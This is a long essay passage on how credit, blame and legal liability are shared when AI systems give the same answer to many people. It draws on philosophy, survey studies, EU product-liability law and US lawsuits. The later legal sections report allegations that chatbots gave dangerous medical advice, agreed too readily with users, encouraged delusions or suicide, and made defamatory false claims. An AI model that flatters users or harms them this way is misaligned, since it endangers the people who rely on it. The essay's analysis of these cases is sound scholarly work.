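The argument depends most on its second step, which is easiest to accept when credit means credit for the writing. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a leaflet on asthma, checks every sentence against the current guidelines and corrects two doses earns credit for the checking but not for the writing. Someone who skips the checking can be blamed for that. Since checking can bring either credit or blame, the asymmetry is really between writing and checking. AI has taken over much of the writing and left people responsible for the checking. How that responsibility is shared when one answer harms many people is a separate question.

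### Dividing credit among a collective

The argument also leaves open what happens to the credit that the user doesn't earn. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark propose that it usually belongs to a collective, which can include the user, the people whose work trained the model and the AI system itself. They think it is a mistake to look for a single creator. Each contributor's share depends on several things that come in degrees:

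- how much difference the contribution made, and whether the output would have been the same without it
- how much control the contributor had over the result
- how original the contribution was
- how much time and effort it took
- whether the contributor pursued an aim of their own and worked without detailed guidance
- how directly the contribution shaped this particular output.

In one example, a man types "cat on a mat" into an image generator and takes the first of four pictures. He had no picture in mind and would have been happy with many others, so the generator has the stronger claim to credit. In another, an artist starts from her own sketch of a polluted ocean held in the palm of a hand and revises the image until it matches what she had planned. She deserves much of the credit, and the generator is closer to a tool. Developers usually make a class of outputs possible without shaping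 any one of them, so they are rarely co-creators. An illustrator whose distinctive style the generator imitates may have a claim, but someone who once posted 27 ordinary photographs of a cat does not.

When many users get the same output, there is often little credit to divide. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark describe a copywriter who has ChatGPT write a Mexican restaurant's website. The text, which includes the phrase "fresh, authentic ingredients", is as generic as the request and the many menus and websites it came from.

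The two accounts differ on whether something useful can exist without being anybody's achievement. Porsdam Mann and his co-authors expect this to happen and call it an "achievement gap". Khosrowi, Finn and Clark close much of the gap by giving the software a share of the credit. They point out that if the man had asked a friend to sketch the cat, the friend would deserve credit, and that denying credit to a system that contributes in a similar way simply assumes that software can't deserve it.

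This seems right if credit is a record of who or what contributed. Readers learn more from a note that ChatGPT supplied a novel's plot than from the novelist's name alone. It is less convincing if credit is deserved praise. The friend could have refused, can enjoy being thanked and may draw better next time because of it. A list of contributions can't show whether anything similar is true of an image generator.

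Repeated discoveries also cause difficulty for the first item on the list, whether the result would have come about anyway. If OpenAI's model had never existed, Anthropic's would still have refuted the hypothesis, and vice versa, so by this test alone neither contributed anything. The collective account can avoid this conclusion because it makes no single feature necessary, so each model can still earn a share of the credit through originality and effort. But a user who typed one generic sentence has none of the other features on the list.

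### How people assign credit and blame

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether ordinary people judge as the asymmetry argument predicts. They surveyed 1,802 people: 448 in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin had either written the post without AI, generated it with a standard model such as ChatGPT, or generated it with a *personalised* model, further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

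The table shows the differences in average ratings. An asterisk marks those that chance would not readily explain.

| | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit lost by using a standard model instead of no AI | 18.5* | 24.7* | 11.8* | no data |
| Credit gained by using a personalised model instead of a standard one | 14.3* | 17.6* | 5.1 | 17.6* |
| Extra blame for using a standard model instead of no AI | 11.4* | 5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
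| Extra blame for using a personalised model instead of a standard one | 1.8 | −2.7 | 5.3* | 3.7 |

A programming error spoiled the no-AI comparison in Singapore. In the other three countries, participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing without AI, but about as much for using a personalised model. They tended to justify this by saying that the personalised model drew on Robin's own earlier work. The type of model made little difference to how much blame Robin received. The only exception, in China, was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to it.

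These results support the claim about credit better than the claim that standards of blame stay the same. British participants blamed Robin more for harmful AI text than for equally harmful text written by hand, although Robin only skimmed the post in both cases. They may have thought that relying on a chatbot was careless in itself. In every country, participants gave higher ratings for blame than for credit, but the researchers caution against comparing the two because the ratings were on separate scales.

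The preference for personalised models seems to extend to pictures. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* describes two further studies, in which 774 people in the UK judged identical paintings presented with different accounts of how they were made. Personalisation raised the credit given for the paintings but did not make them seem more beautiful.

In both experiments, participants were not told whether anyone else had received the same output. A personalised model would probably be less likely to give its user an answer that other people also got, so participants may have rewarded Robin partly because nobody else was likely to have the same text. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants that three hundred strangers had received the same post.

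### What the other recipients reveal

Suppose the owner of a bakery is proud of her motto until she meets a garage owner with the same one. She deserves no less credit after the meeting than before, because nothing about how she got the motto has changed. If she typed one sentence and accepted the first reply, the motto never depended on her or her bakery. She deserved little credit all along, but had no way to tell until then. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark call this an illusion of creatorship. Users feel that they steered the result because they never see what a slightly different request, or a different person's, would have produced.

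If she had instead spent a week on drafts, rejected forty of them and built the line from a phrase her grandfather used, its match with the garage owner's motto would be a coincidence. She would keep the credit, as the second of the two poets does.

Other people's success does sometimes affect credit. Credit for being first depends on nobody having been earlier, so a laboratory can lose it if an older proof turns up. Matching results can also show that a task was easier than it looked. When two companies' models refute a 27-year-old hypothesis in the same month, the most likely explanation is that AI systems in general have become good enough, so less of the result can be attributed to either company's particular skill. Even then, the work itself deserves as much credit as before, and people have only learned more about how much of it was due to the worker and how much to the tools.

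To check whether another business would get her motto, the baker can send the chatbot the same request with a garage's details in place of her own.

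## Who is morally responsible for an answer given to many people

A baker who deserves little credit for her motto deserves no blame for it either. Responsibility matters more when a shared answer is wrong and people act on it. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, it tells them all yes, and forty fall ill. "Who is responsible?" can mean several things here, and the answer to each may be a different person or company.

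### Causing, blame, answering and preventing

Being responsible for something can simply mean having caused it. The developer's training caused the model to approve the two medicines. If the model learned the mistake from a reference book, the book's editors helped cause it too.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame as causation plus fault, where fault can be intent to harm, recklessness or negligence. If the model's source was the standard reference book and nobody had reason to doubt it, the developer may have helped to cause forty illnesses without being at fault.

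Someone may also have to *answer* for an outcome, which means explaining it to people who are entitled to ask and perhaps accepting a penalty. For the medicines, they might include the patients, their lawyers, a regulator and journalists. The person who has to answer may not be the person at fault. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company officer may have to answer because of their position, and others because they can explain what happened or afford to pay for it.

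Finally, someone may have a duty to prevent further cases. Anyone who can correct the answer has a reason to do so, whoever made the mistake. Someone who neglects this duty can be to blame for later cases. If the developer learns on Monday that the answer is wrong but does not correct it until Friday, it is to blame for the people who asked in between and fell ill as a result, even if it was not to blame for the first forty.

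### Harm to patients and loss to a population

Each of the forty patients can say what happened to them and demand an explanation. But when a thousand people's chatbots all leave out the same cause of inflation, none of those people has a right to hear about that cause, and probably none could show that missing it harmed them, even if the public makes worse decisions as a result.

When many people get the same answer, the resulting loss may not wrong anyone in particular. It is hard to blame anyone for it, because each answer may have been reasonable. But a duty to prevent the loss doesn't require a victim. A library has a reason to keep the last copy of a book that nobody has borrowed for years, even though it doesn't owe the book to any one reader. Anthropic accepts something like this duty. It wants Claude to avoid contributing to "a homogenization of views", because Claude talks to so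 many people at once.

The three hundred business owners with the same motto fall between these cases. They are identifiable, and each received a motto that works poorly, but most of them lost very little.

### The case against the developer

The argument for blaming the developer has four premises:

1. The developer determines how the model answers everyone who asks, so its choice works as a policy and not as a single act.
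2. The developer can see which answers the model repeats.
3. It could correct or vary those answers at an acceptable cost.
4. Anyone who keeps a harmful policy that they could have recognised and changed at an acceptable cost is to blame for the harm.

People can adopt a policy by choosing a method, without deciding each result. A town that puts its traffic lights on a timer has set a rule for all drivers without deciding to stop any particular one. So the first premise can hold even though nobody at the company decided to approve these two medicines. Engineers chose the training data and the rewards, and this answer was one of countless results. Anthropic, which compares its model's decisions to policies, also calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude".

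Judging the chatbot's answers as a policy can also help the developer's defence, because a fair judgement of a policy must count everyone it affects. Suppose the chatbot misinforms 1 per cent of the people who ask it about medicines, and the sources these people would otherwise have used misinform 3 per cent. Among a million users, 10,000 are then misinformed instead of 30,000. Refusing to discuss medicines would also be a policy, and it would send all these users back to the worse sources. So the developer is to blame only if a better policy was available.

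A developer can check how often its model repeats an answer by sending it the same request a thousand times, as outside researchers do. Anthropic says it can also see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal. But a developer can't tell from repetition alone whether an answer is right, and its records don't show how rival models answer or what people do with the answers.

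The developer can, however, find out which questions are common, and this affects how much checking is reasonable. If a pharmacist charges £50 to check an answer that a million people will receive, the check costs a two-hundredth of a penny per person, compared with £50 if only one person will receive it. The developer therefore has little excuse for leaving answers to the most common questions about medicines unchecked, but a much better excuse for a mistake about a rare combination of medicines.

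Whether a remedy's drawbacks are acceptable depends on the request. Developers can make mottos more varied, but doing so carelessly can make factual answers less reliable. A company that gives up some quality for variety may also lose customers, who won't notice the benefit. An answer about inflation that names seven causes instead of five takes a few more seconds to read. The argument against the developer is strongest for common questions with serious consequences, and weak for mottos.

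### The deployer

Suppose the thousand people asked through an app that a pharmacy chain built on the developer's model. The chain chose the model and knows its users are patients. It can make the app ask about kidney disease before answering, or have its own pharmacists check the app's answers to the most common questions. Anthropic says deployers, which it calls operators, take on responsibility for appropriate use within their platforms when they accept its policies.

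In its defence, the chain can say that it didn't train the model, can't inspect the training data and may not be able to change the sampling settings. It sees only its own customers' conversations, so it may not know that the same mistake is reaching people through other apps. These limits are a good excuse for missing an obscure error, but a poor one for offering medical advice through a system the chain had no means of testing. An agreement between the developer and the chain also can't settle what either of them owes to patients, who had no part in it.

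A deployer can also take on duties by making promises. If a company uses a chatbot to write slogans and sells them as one of a kind, its customers rely on that claim. The company has a record of every slogan it has sold, so it could easily search for duplicates before each sale. A deployer that offers a general chatbot and makes no such promise owes its users less.

### The user

The argument for holding users responsible is that they chose to rely on the answer, were warned and could have checked it. ChatGPT's warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that this warning shifts the work of checking to users, while the system's confident tone encourages them to trust what they read.

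The warning is also the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. If a million people each spent ten minutes checking the same answer about medicines, they would spend 19 years in total on a job that one pharmacist could do once. Those who checked with a second chatbot might get the same mistake again.

But users know things that nobody else does, such as what other illnesses they have and what they plan to do with the answer. The rarer or more personal the request, the more of the checking we can fairly expect them to do. Anthropic argues that when users give false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm shifts to them.

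Users who pass an answer on to others have a stronger duty to check it than those who risk only their own health. Maitra and colleagues agree that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing false AI-generated information. Clients pay a lawyer for her judgement, and she can deserve blame for false text she didn't check even if she would have earned little credit had it been right.

Users who can't see other people's answers aren't responsible for the repetition, because they can't know that many others received the same answer. This excuse is weaker for people who know how models behave. A journalist who has read that chatbots keep naming the same five causes of inflation, for example, could look for causes they leave out.

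### Whether tiny contributions count

Perhaps nobody is responsible when the range of ideas narrows, because each person contributes so little to it. If one more blogger repeats the five usual causes of inflation, no reader will notice. The same is true of every other blogger, so none of them seems to do anything wrong, even if together they crowd out every other explanation.

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that this reasoning is mistaken. In one example, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little to notice. If unnoticeable effects didn't matter, nobody would have a reason to add more once a little water was in the cart. Yet if everyone contributes,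 each man gets a whole pint.

He also gives a harmful version, in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel what any one torturer adds, but together the torturers inflict severe pain.

Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. The first is that a single act causes a thousand tiny increases in pain, which add up to a large total. The second is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. In 1984 he preferred the second explanation, because some people doubt that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing.

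The appeal to groups also covers cases where several people each do enough to cause the whole harm. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither can escape blame by saying that the other would have killed him anyway. Developers whose models all approve the same dangerous combination are in a similar position. Each could say that its users would have got the same wrong answer elsewhere, but together the developers left users without a correct answer. The comparison is imperfect because the shooters intended to kill, while the developers may not know about the mistake.

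Parfit's principle also depends on knowledge. Under it, people act wrongly when they know what their acts do together and believe that enough others will act the same way. The torturers meet this condition, but most bloggers don't know how many others have received the same text. The principle therefore applies more readily to developers, who can find out.

Developers also have to consider small risks. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If there are many reactors, each with many parts that could fail on any day, the engineers soon take that risk a million times, and a catastrophe follows. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in a million medical conversations will give about ten a day if it has ten million such conversations daily.

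### Doubts about blaming the group

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the question of imperceptible harm in real disasters. After the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, many people reportedly suffered harms too small to perceive.

Philosophers have disagreed more about the appeal to groups. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) addresses a dispute over whether an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set. Parfit had already changed his mind in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, where he wrote of his earlier view, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He had come to think that the total effect of each act was enough to explain these cases. He also objected that it is hard to say who belongs to a group without first asking whose acts have some effect, however small.

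On this later view, a person has no reason to add water to a cart that is already full, because it would only overflow. A blogger can't similarly excuse repeating the same five causes as everyone else by saying that one more repetition does no further damage, because a different answer would still add variety. In the ten-story anthology, once all the writers have used the chatbot's idea, one who goes back to their own raises the book's value from 7 to 13.

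This doesn't mean the blogger has done anything seriously wrong. People are free to write about ordinary things in ordinary ways, and a clear account of five causes may serve readers better than one that strains to find a sixth. The blogger has some reason to add variety, but other reasons easily outweigh it. A developer has a stronger reason to add variety, because one change to its model can affect a million accounts.

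Parfit suggests imagining that effects scattered across many people all fall on one person, to help us take them seriously. For example, a design that wastes ten seconds for each of ten million users wastes as much time as one that takes more than three years from a single user. This test works for time, money and pain, but not for a loss of variety, because that loss consists in people becoming more alike, which can't happen to one person alone.

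### Too many people to blame

Even when contributions are large, it can be hard to work out who made them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, when writing about government officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996 and described three other obstacles to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a person, and software companies own their products while denying liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisit her argument.

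A wrong answer about medicines could involve the editor of a reference book, the engineers who chose the training text, the workers who rated answers, the manager who set the release date and the pharmacy that built the app. Each can truthfully say that someone else could have caught the mistake.

Each of the many people who contribute to an answer can still deserve more than a small share of blame. Thompson argued that officials remain personally responsible for what they contribute, even when many others are involved. Parfit similarly denies that blame is a fixed quantity to be divided up. Two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve only half the blame a lone murderer would. If three people should each have checked an answer and none of them did, each may be as much to blame as if the job had been theirs alone.

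A company can also decide in advance who is accountable for the model's medical advice. This gives patients someone to ask and gives that person a reason to look for mistakes, though it won't show who was at fault.

### Nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't always do so, and it would then be unfair to hold them responsible. This differs from the problem of many hands, where several people may be at fault and the difficulty is to identify them, because in a responsibility gap nobody is at fault.

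One reply is that developers can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. An airline doesn't know which suitcases it will lose next year, but it knows it will lose some. A developer likewise knows its model will give some wrong answers about medicines. Releasing the model without reasonable checks can therefore be negligent, even if nobody could have predicted a particular wrong answer.

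Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard, for example, argues that practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Separating the kinds of responsibility supports a weaker version of this view. If everyone took reasonable care with the medicines, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same can be true when a well-tested drug has an unforeseeable side effect. The AI's developer would still have to explain what happened and correct the answer.

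The gap in responsibility is harder to close when a population's ideas become narrower, because no single answer was careless, nobody can point to an injury and nobody demands an explanation. This kind of loss will probably go unnoticed unless someone has already accepted a duty to look for it.

### Whom the public blames

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with a total of 1,153 participants, on AI systems that made harmful decisions about people. Participants assigned high levels of blame to both the developers and the users of these systems. The users were people who used a system to make decisions about others, so their position is closer to the pharmacy chain's than to its patients'.

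How much participants blamed developers depended more on how unfair the decision seemed, while how much they blamed users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Simple explanations of a decision did not change how much they blamed anyone unless the explanations revealed obvious discrimination, such as a decision based on race or gender. Participants then blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI system. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Participants who thought it made sense blamed the system as much as they blamed the developers and users.

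Some scholars worry that companies could use AI systems to deflect blame. The high ratings for developers and users suggest that this doesn't happen automatically. In the earlier survey about Robin's harmful blog post, participants also blamed a person for publishing AI-written text. But these studies don't show whether people would blame a developer more if they learned that a thousand others had received the same wrong answer.

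### Whether scale adds a wrong

A decision that is harmless in isolation might become wrong when one system makes it everywhere. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in 2022 that this can happen in hiring and lending.

They begin with a single arbitrary decision, meaning one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's aims. Suppose an employer interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. This is foolish, but the employer doesn't owe applicants a well-run business, so arbitrariness alone doesn't wrong them. Applicants could complain if the employer had promised to use other criteria, or if the rule were a way to exclude people of a certain race. Otherwise they can apply to another employer, who will have different quirks.

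If every employer uses the same screening system, however, the people it rejects have no other employer to turn to. Being shut out of most jobs harms a person so much that it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers choose good workers may not be enough to justify it. For Creel and Hellman, the main problem is how many opportunities a person loses and how important those opportunities are. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) connects this "systemic exclusion" with what other researchers call outcome homogenisation and algorithmic blackballing.

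*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how often different decision-makers fail the same people. It divides the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5 per cent of applicants will be rejected by all three. If the employers share one system that rejects half, 50 per cent will be, so the ratio is 4. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

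This argument applies only partly to chatbots' answers. In hiring, one person faces many decisions, so the damage accumulates. In the medicine example, each patient receives one answer, which does them no more harm if others receive it too. Giving the same answer to many people therefore does not by itself wrong any of them in a new way.

The argument carries over better when the same person keeps getting bad answers. Someone with a rare disability might ask about medicines, exercise and travel, and each time receive advice meant for other people. If every company's model fails in the same way, switching chatbots won't help. Their complaint is then much like that of the applicant whom every employer rejects. It is usually weaker, because people can ignore a chatbot and call a pharmacist, whereas an applicant can't ignore a rejection. The complaint becomes stronger if chatbots replace pharmacists.

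Creel and Hellman's remedy, adding some randomness, also carries over only partly. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, and one system misses only Alice while another misses only Juan. Choosing between the systems at random for each vacancy gives both applicants a chance without making the selection less accurate. Random variation would also suit mottos, but giving every patient an equal chance of a wrong answer about their medicines would not help them.

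### A misprint, a doctor and a thousand questions

Suppose a misprint in a medical textbook changes a dose from 5 milligrams to 50, and thousands of students read it. The publisher's single mistake does more harm as more people read it. Whether the publisher is also more to blame depends on how much blame should reflect luck. On one view Parfit discusses, blame depends partly on the harm someone actually causes. He prefers a view he associates with Kant, on which blame depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. In his example, someone who has left a baby in the bath runs upstairs to check. On the view he prefers, that person has behaved equally badly whether or not the baby has drowned.

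Suppose two publishers each expect to sell 10,000 copies of similar books and skip the proofreading, but one sells only 100. On the view Parfit prefers, they are equally to blame. But a publisher that expects 10,000 readers takes a greater risk by skipping proofreading than someone who prints ten copies for friends. Scale can therefore increase blame without any appeal to luck, if the person knew beforehand how many people would be affected. The developer of a popular chatbot knows before releasing a model that a great many people will rely on it.

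A doctor who gives the same bad advice to a thousand patients differs from the publisher because the doctor makes a new decision each time, and some of the patients come back ill. The first mistake may be excusable, but repeating it becomes harder to excuse as more patients return ill.

The chatbot's answer is like the misprint in that it comes from choices made before anyone asked, and like the doctor's advice in that each person receives it privately and can't tell that others have received it too. The developer doesn't automatically hear from people who fall ill, but ignorance is a weak defence if it has made no effort to find out, just as it would be for a doctor who arranged never to see the same patient twice.

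Who is most to blame for the thousand wrong answers depends on how they came about.

| What happened | Who seems most to blame |
|---|---|
| The model repeated an error from a standard reference book, and reasonable checks did not catch it | Perhaps nobody |
| The developer received reports of the mistake for a month and did nothing | The developer |
| The pharmacy chain removed a question about kidney disease to make its app quicker to use | The deployer |
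| A patient falsely told the app that they had no other illnesses | That patient, for their own case |
| A nurse copied the answer into a leaflet without checking it | The nurse, for harm to the leaflet's readers |

More than one of these can be true at once, and blaming the nurse would not excuse a developer that had ignored the reports.

Whoever is to blame, someone should warn the people who already have the wrong answer. A publisher can issue a correction, and a doctor can phone patients. If users have accounts, the developer or the pharmacy chain may be able to find those who asked about the two medicines and message them. Some users would object to having their private conversations searched, but most would probably want to be told about a combination that could kill them.

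## What the law says about an output repeated to many people

A patient who fell ill after a chatbot approved two medicines may want compensation. To get it from a court, the patient normally has to show that:

- the company owed the patient a legal duty
- it was careless, or its product was defective
- the carelessness or defect caused the illness
- the law compensates that kind of damage.

None of these depends on whether anyone else received the same answer. A company can owe compensation for an answer it gave only once, and repeating an answer doesn't by itself make the company liable. But the answers other people received can make it much easier to prove carelessness, a defect or causation.

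### What other people's answers can prove

A single wrong answer could be a rare accident of sampling. But if the patient's lawyers send the same question a thousand times and the model approves the medicines in 950 replies, the mistake is clearly a fault in the model. The test also suggests that the developer could have found the mistake just as easily, and if earlier patients had complained, the developer already knew about it.

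Having many cases can also help prove causation. Suppose all thousand people who got the answer took both medicines, and forty fell ill. If ten of them would have fallen ill anyway, the medicines caused about thirty of the forty illnesses, so there is a 75 per cent chance that they caused any given patient's illness. US civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, and 75 per cent is above that standard. But if thirty would have fallen ill anyway, the chance is 25 per cent, and the same kind of evidence counts against every patient.

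Each patient must still prove that the answer caused their harm. Someone who would have taken both medicines whatever the chatbot said can't prove that. US federal courts therefore let one person claim damages for a whole class only if the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones. The patients share the question of whether the answer was wrong, but a court would have to decide separately whether each of them followed it.

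If two companies' chatbots both misled the same patient, and either chatbot's answer would have been enough to cause the harm by itself, US courts generally won't let either company avoid liability by blaming the other.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a product that is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software, including AI systems that people use online, counts as a product, and AI developers count as manufacturers.

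The new rules cover products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. A later correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products remain under rules from 1985. Two patients could therefore get the same wrong answer in 2027 but have different rights, because one used a model released in November 2026 and the other used one released in January 2027. An update can bring an older model under the new rules only if it changes the model substantially.

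Repetition of an output matters under several of the rules. Once a claimant proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause such damage. According to the directive's preamble, this presumption is based mainly on "similar cases", so forty patients with the same symptoms are in a better position than one patient alone. The company can still try to disprove the link.

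A court may also find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's highest court took this approach to pacemakers in 2015. All users of one version of a model arguably have the same product, so the first patient to win could make it easier for others to prove a defect. But the comparison with pacemakers is imperfect, because a model can give dangerous answers about one pair of medicines and reliable answers about every other, and it may answer the next person correctly.

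The directive also bans caps on liability. Under the 1985 rules, a country could limit the total a manufacturer paid for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, so each person could receive less when many were harmed. Germany set its limit at €85 million. If one defect injured 2,000 people who each lost €100,000, each would have received €42,500.

A developer is not liable if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless a country drops this defence, as Finland does. Showing that rival models made the same mistake would not be enough if a medical journal had already described the danger. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes does not make a defective product safe, and terms of use cannot exclude liability to an injured person. But a court can reduce a patient's compensation if the patient was also careless.

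If the patients used a pharmacy chain's app that contained a defective model, they could claim the full amount from either the chain or the model's developer. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the chain's own design caused the defect, for example by removing a question about kidney disease.

### Whether an answer is software or information

A developer's liability under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive depends on whether a wrong answer counts as a defect in the software. The directive states in its preamble that information is not a product, and that product liability should not apply to the content of files such as e-books. A developer could argue that its chatbot worked properly but supplied bad information, as a book might.

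The EU's highest court decided a similar case in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the size of its readership made no difference.

A chatbot user has a better argument than the newspaper reader, because a chatbot's software generates the answer, as it is designed to, whereas the newspaper's advice had nothing to do with its paper and ink. According to the preamble, AI systems are also among the software that can cause damage when it runs, and developers should design algorithms that prevent hazardous behaviour. Still, a court could decide that the software worked properly and only the words were wrong. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*,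 expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify compensation.

Even if an answer can be a defect, the directive covers only three kinds of damage: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except property used only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It excludes financial loss that doesn't result from one of these. Under the directive, the owners of three hundred companies with the same motto would get no compensation, and neither would the public for hearing a narrower range of explanations for inflation. National contract or negligence law might still help an owner whose supplier had promised a unique motto.

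EU countries are adopting the directive at different speeds. Less than four months before the 9 December 2026 deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not yet put a bill to parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, but courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

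The European Commission also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for their return, and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

### The US suits against OpenAI

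On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good reason. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, and encouragement of delusions, violence and suicide. The states also accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

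OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also called for industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The October suits are at an early stage, and nine state courts may reach different conclusions about much the same conduct.

These cases avoid some of the difficulty of proving each person's loss, because many consumer protection laws let a state seek penalties for a misleading claim without showing that each customer relied on it. Repetition can multiply the penalty. Arizona's law, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In 2022 a California appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.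 But the states mainly accuse OpenAI of repeating its own assurances about ChatGPT, so a penalty would not necessarily rise with the number of people who got the same wrong answer.

Private suits depend more on individual conversations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of use. OpenAI responded that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. Bernard and Hendrix report that California courts have combined many of the earlier cases in one coordinated proceeding. This lets a judge deal with shared questions together, but each claimant must still prove their own injury.

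The people in such cases received different responses, and the alleged common fault is a tendency that led to those responses, such as agreeing too readily with users. Evidence that ChatGPT agrees with delusions across thousands of conversations would help these claimants, but evidence that it gives everyone the same metaphor for time would not.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed this kind of claim against another company, Character.AI, in an early ruling. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle this and several other families' cases in January 2026, so the case never reached trial or appeal.

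### False statements about a person

Defamation law protects people's reputations from false statements made to others. A chatbot can make such a statement to one user or to thousands, so the number of recipients matters more in defamation than in most other legal claims.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely accused Mark Walters, a US radio host, of embezzling money. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The court found that the journalist, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings and other signs that the answer was unreliable, could not reasonably have taken the accusation as fact. It also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss.

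If a thousand people had received the accusation, they would all have received the same warnings, but some would probably have believed it and avoided Walters. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleged this kind of harm when it sued Google in 2025. It claimed that customers cancelled contracts after one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, included a false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

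A Munich court took a stricter view of these summaries in a case about two publishers that Google's AI had falsely linked to scams. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words and held the company liable for false claims in them. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google is contesting the decision. If the decision stands, a company that writes a summary can't use the defense available to one that only lists other people's pages.

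In the United States, public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit but left the new questions about AI for later (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck had also sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

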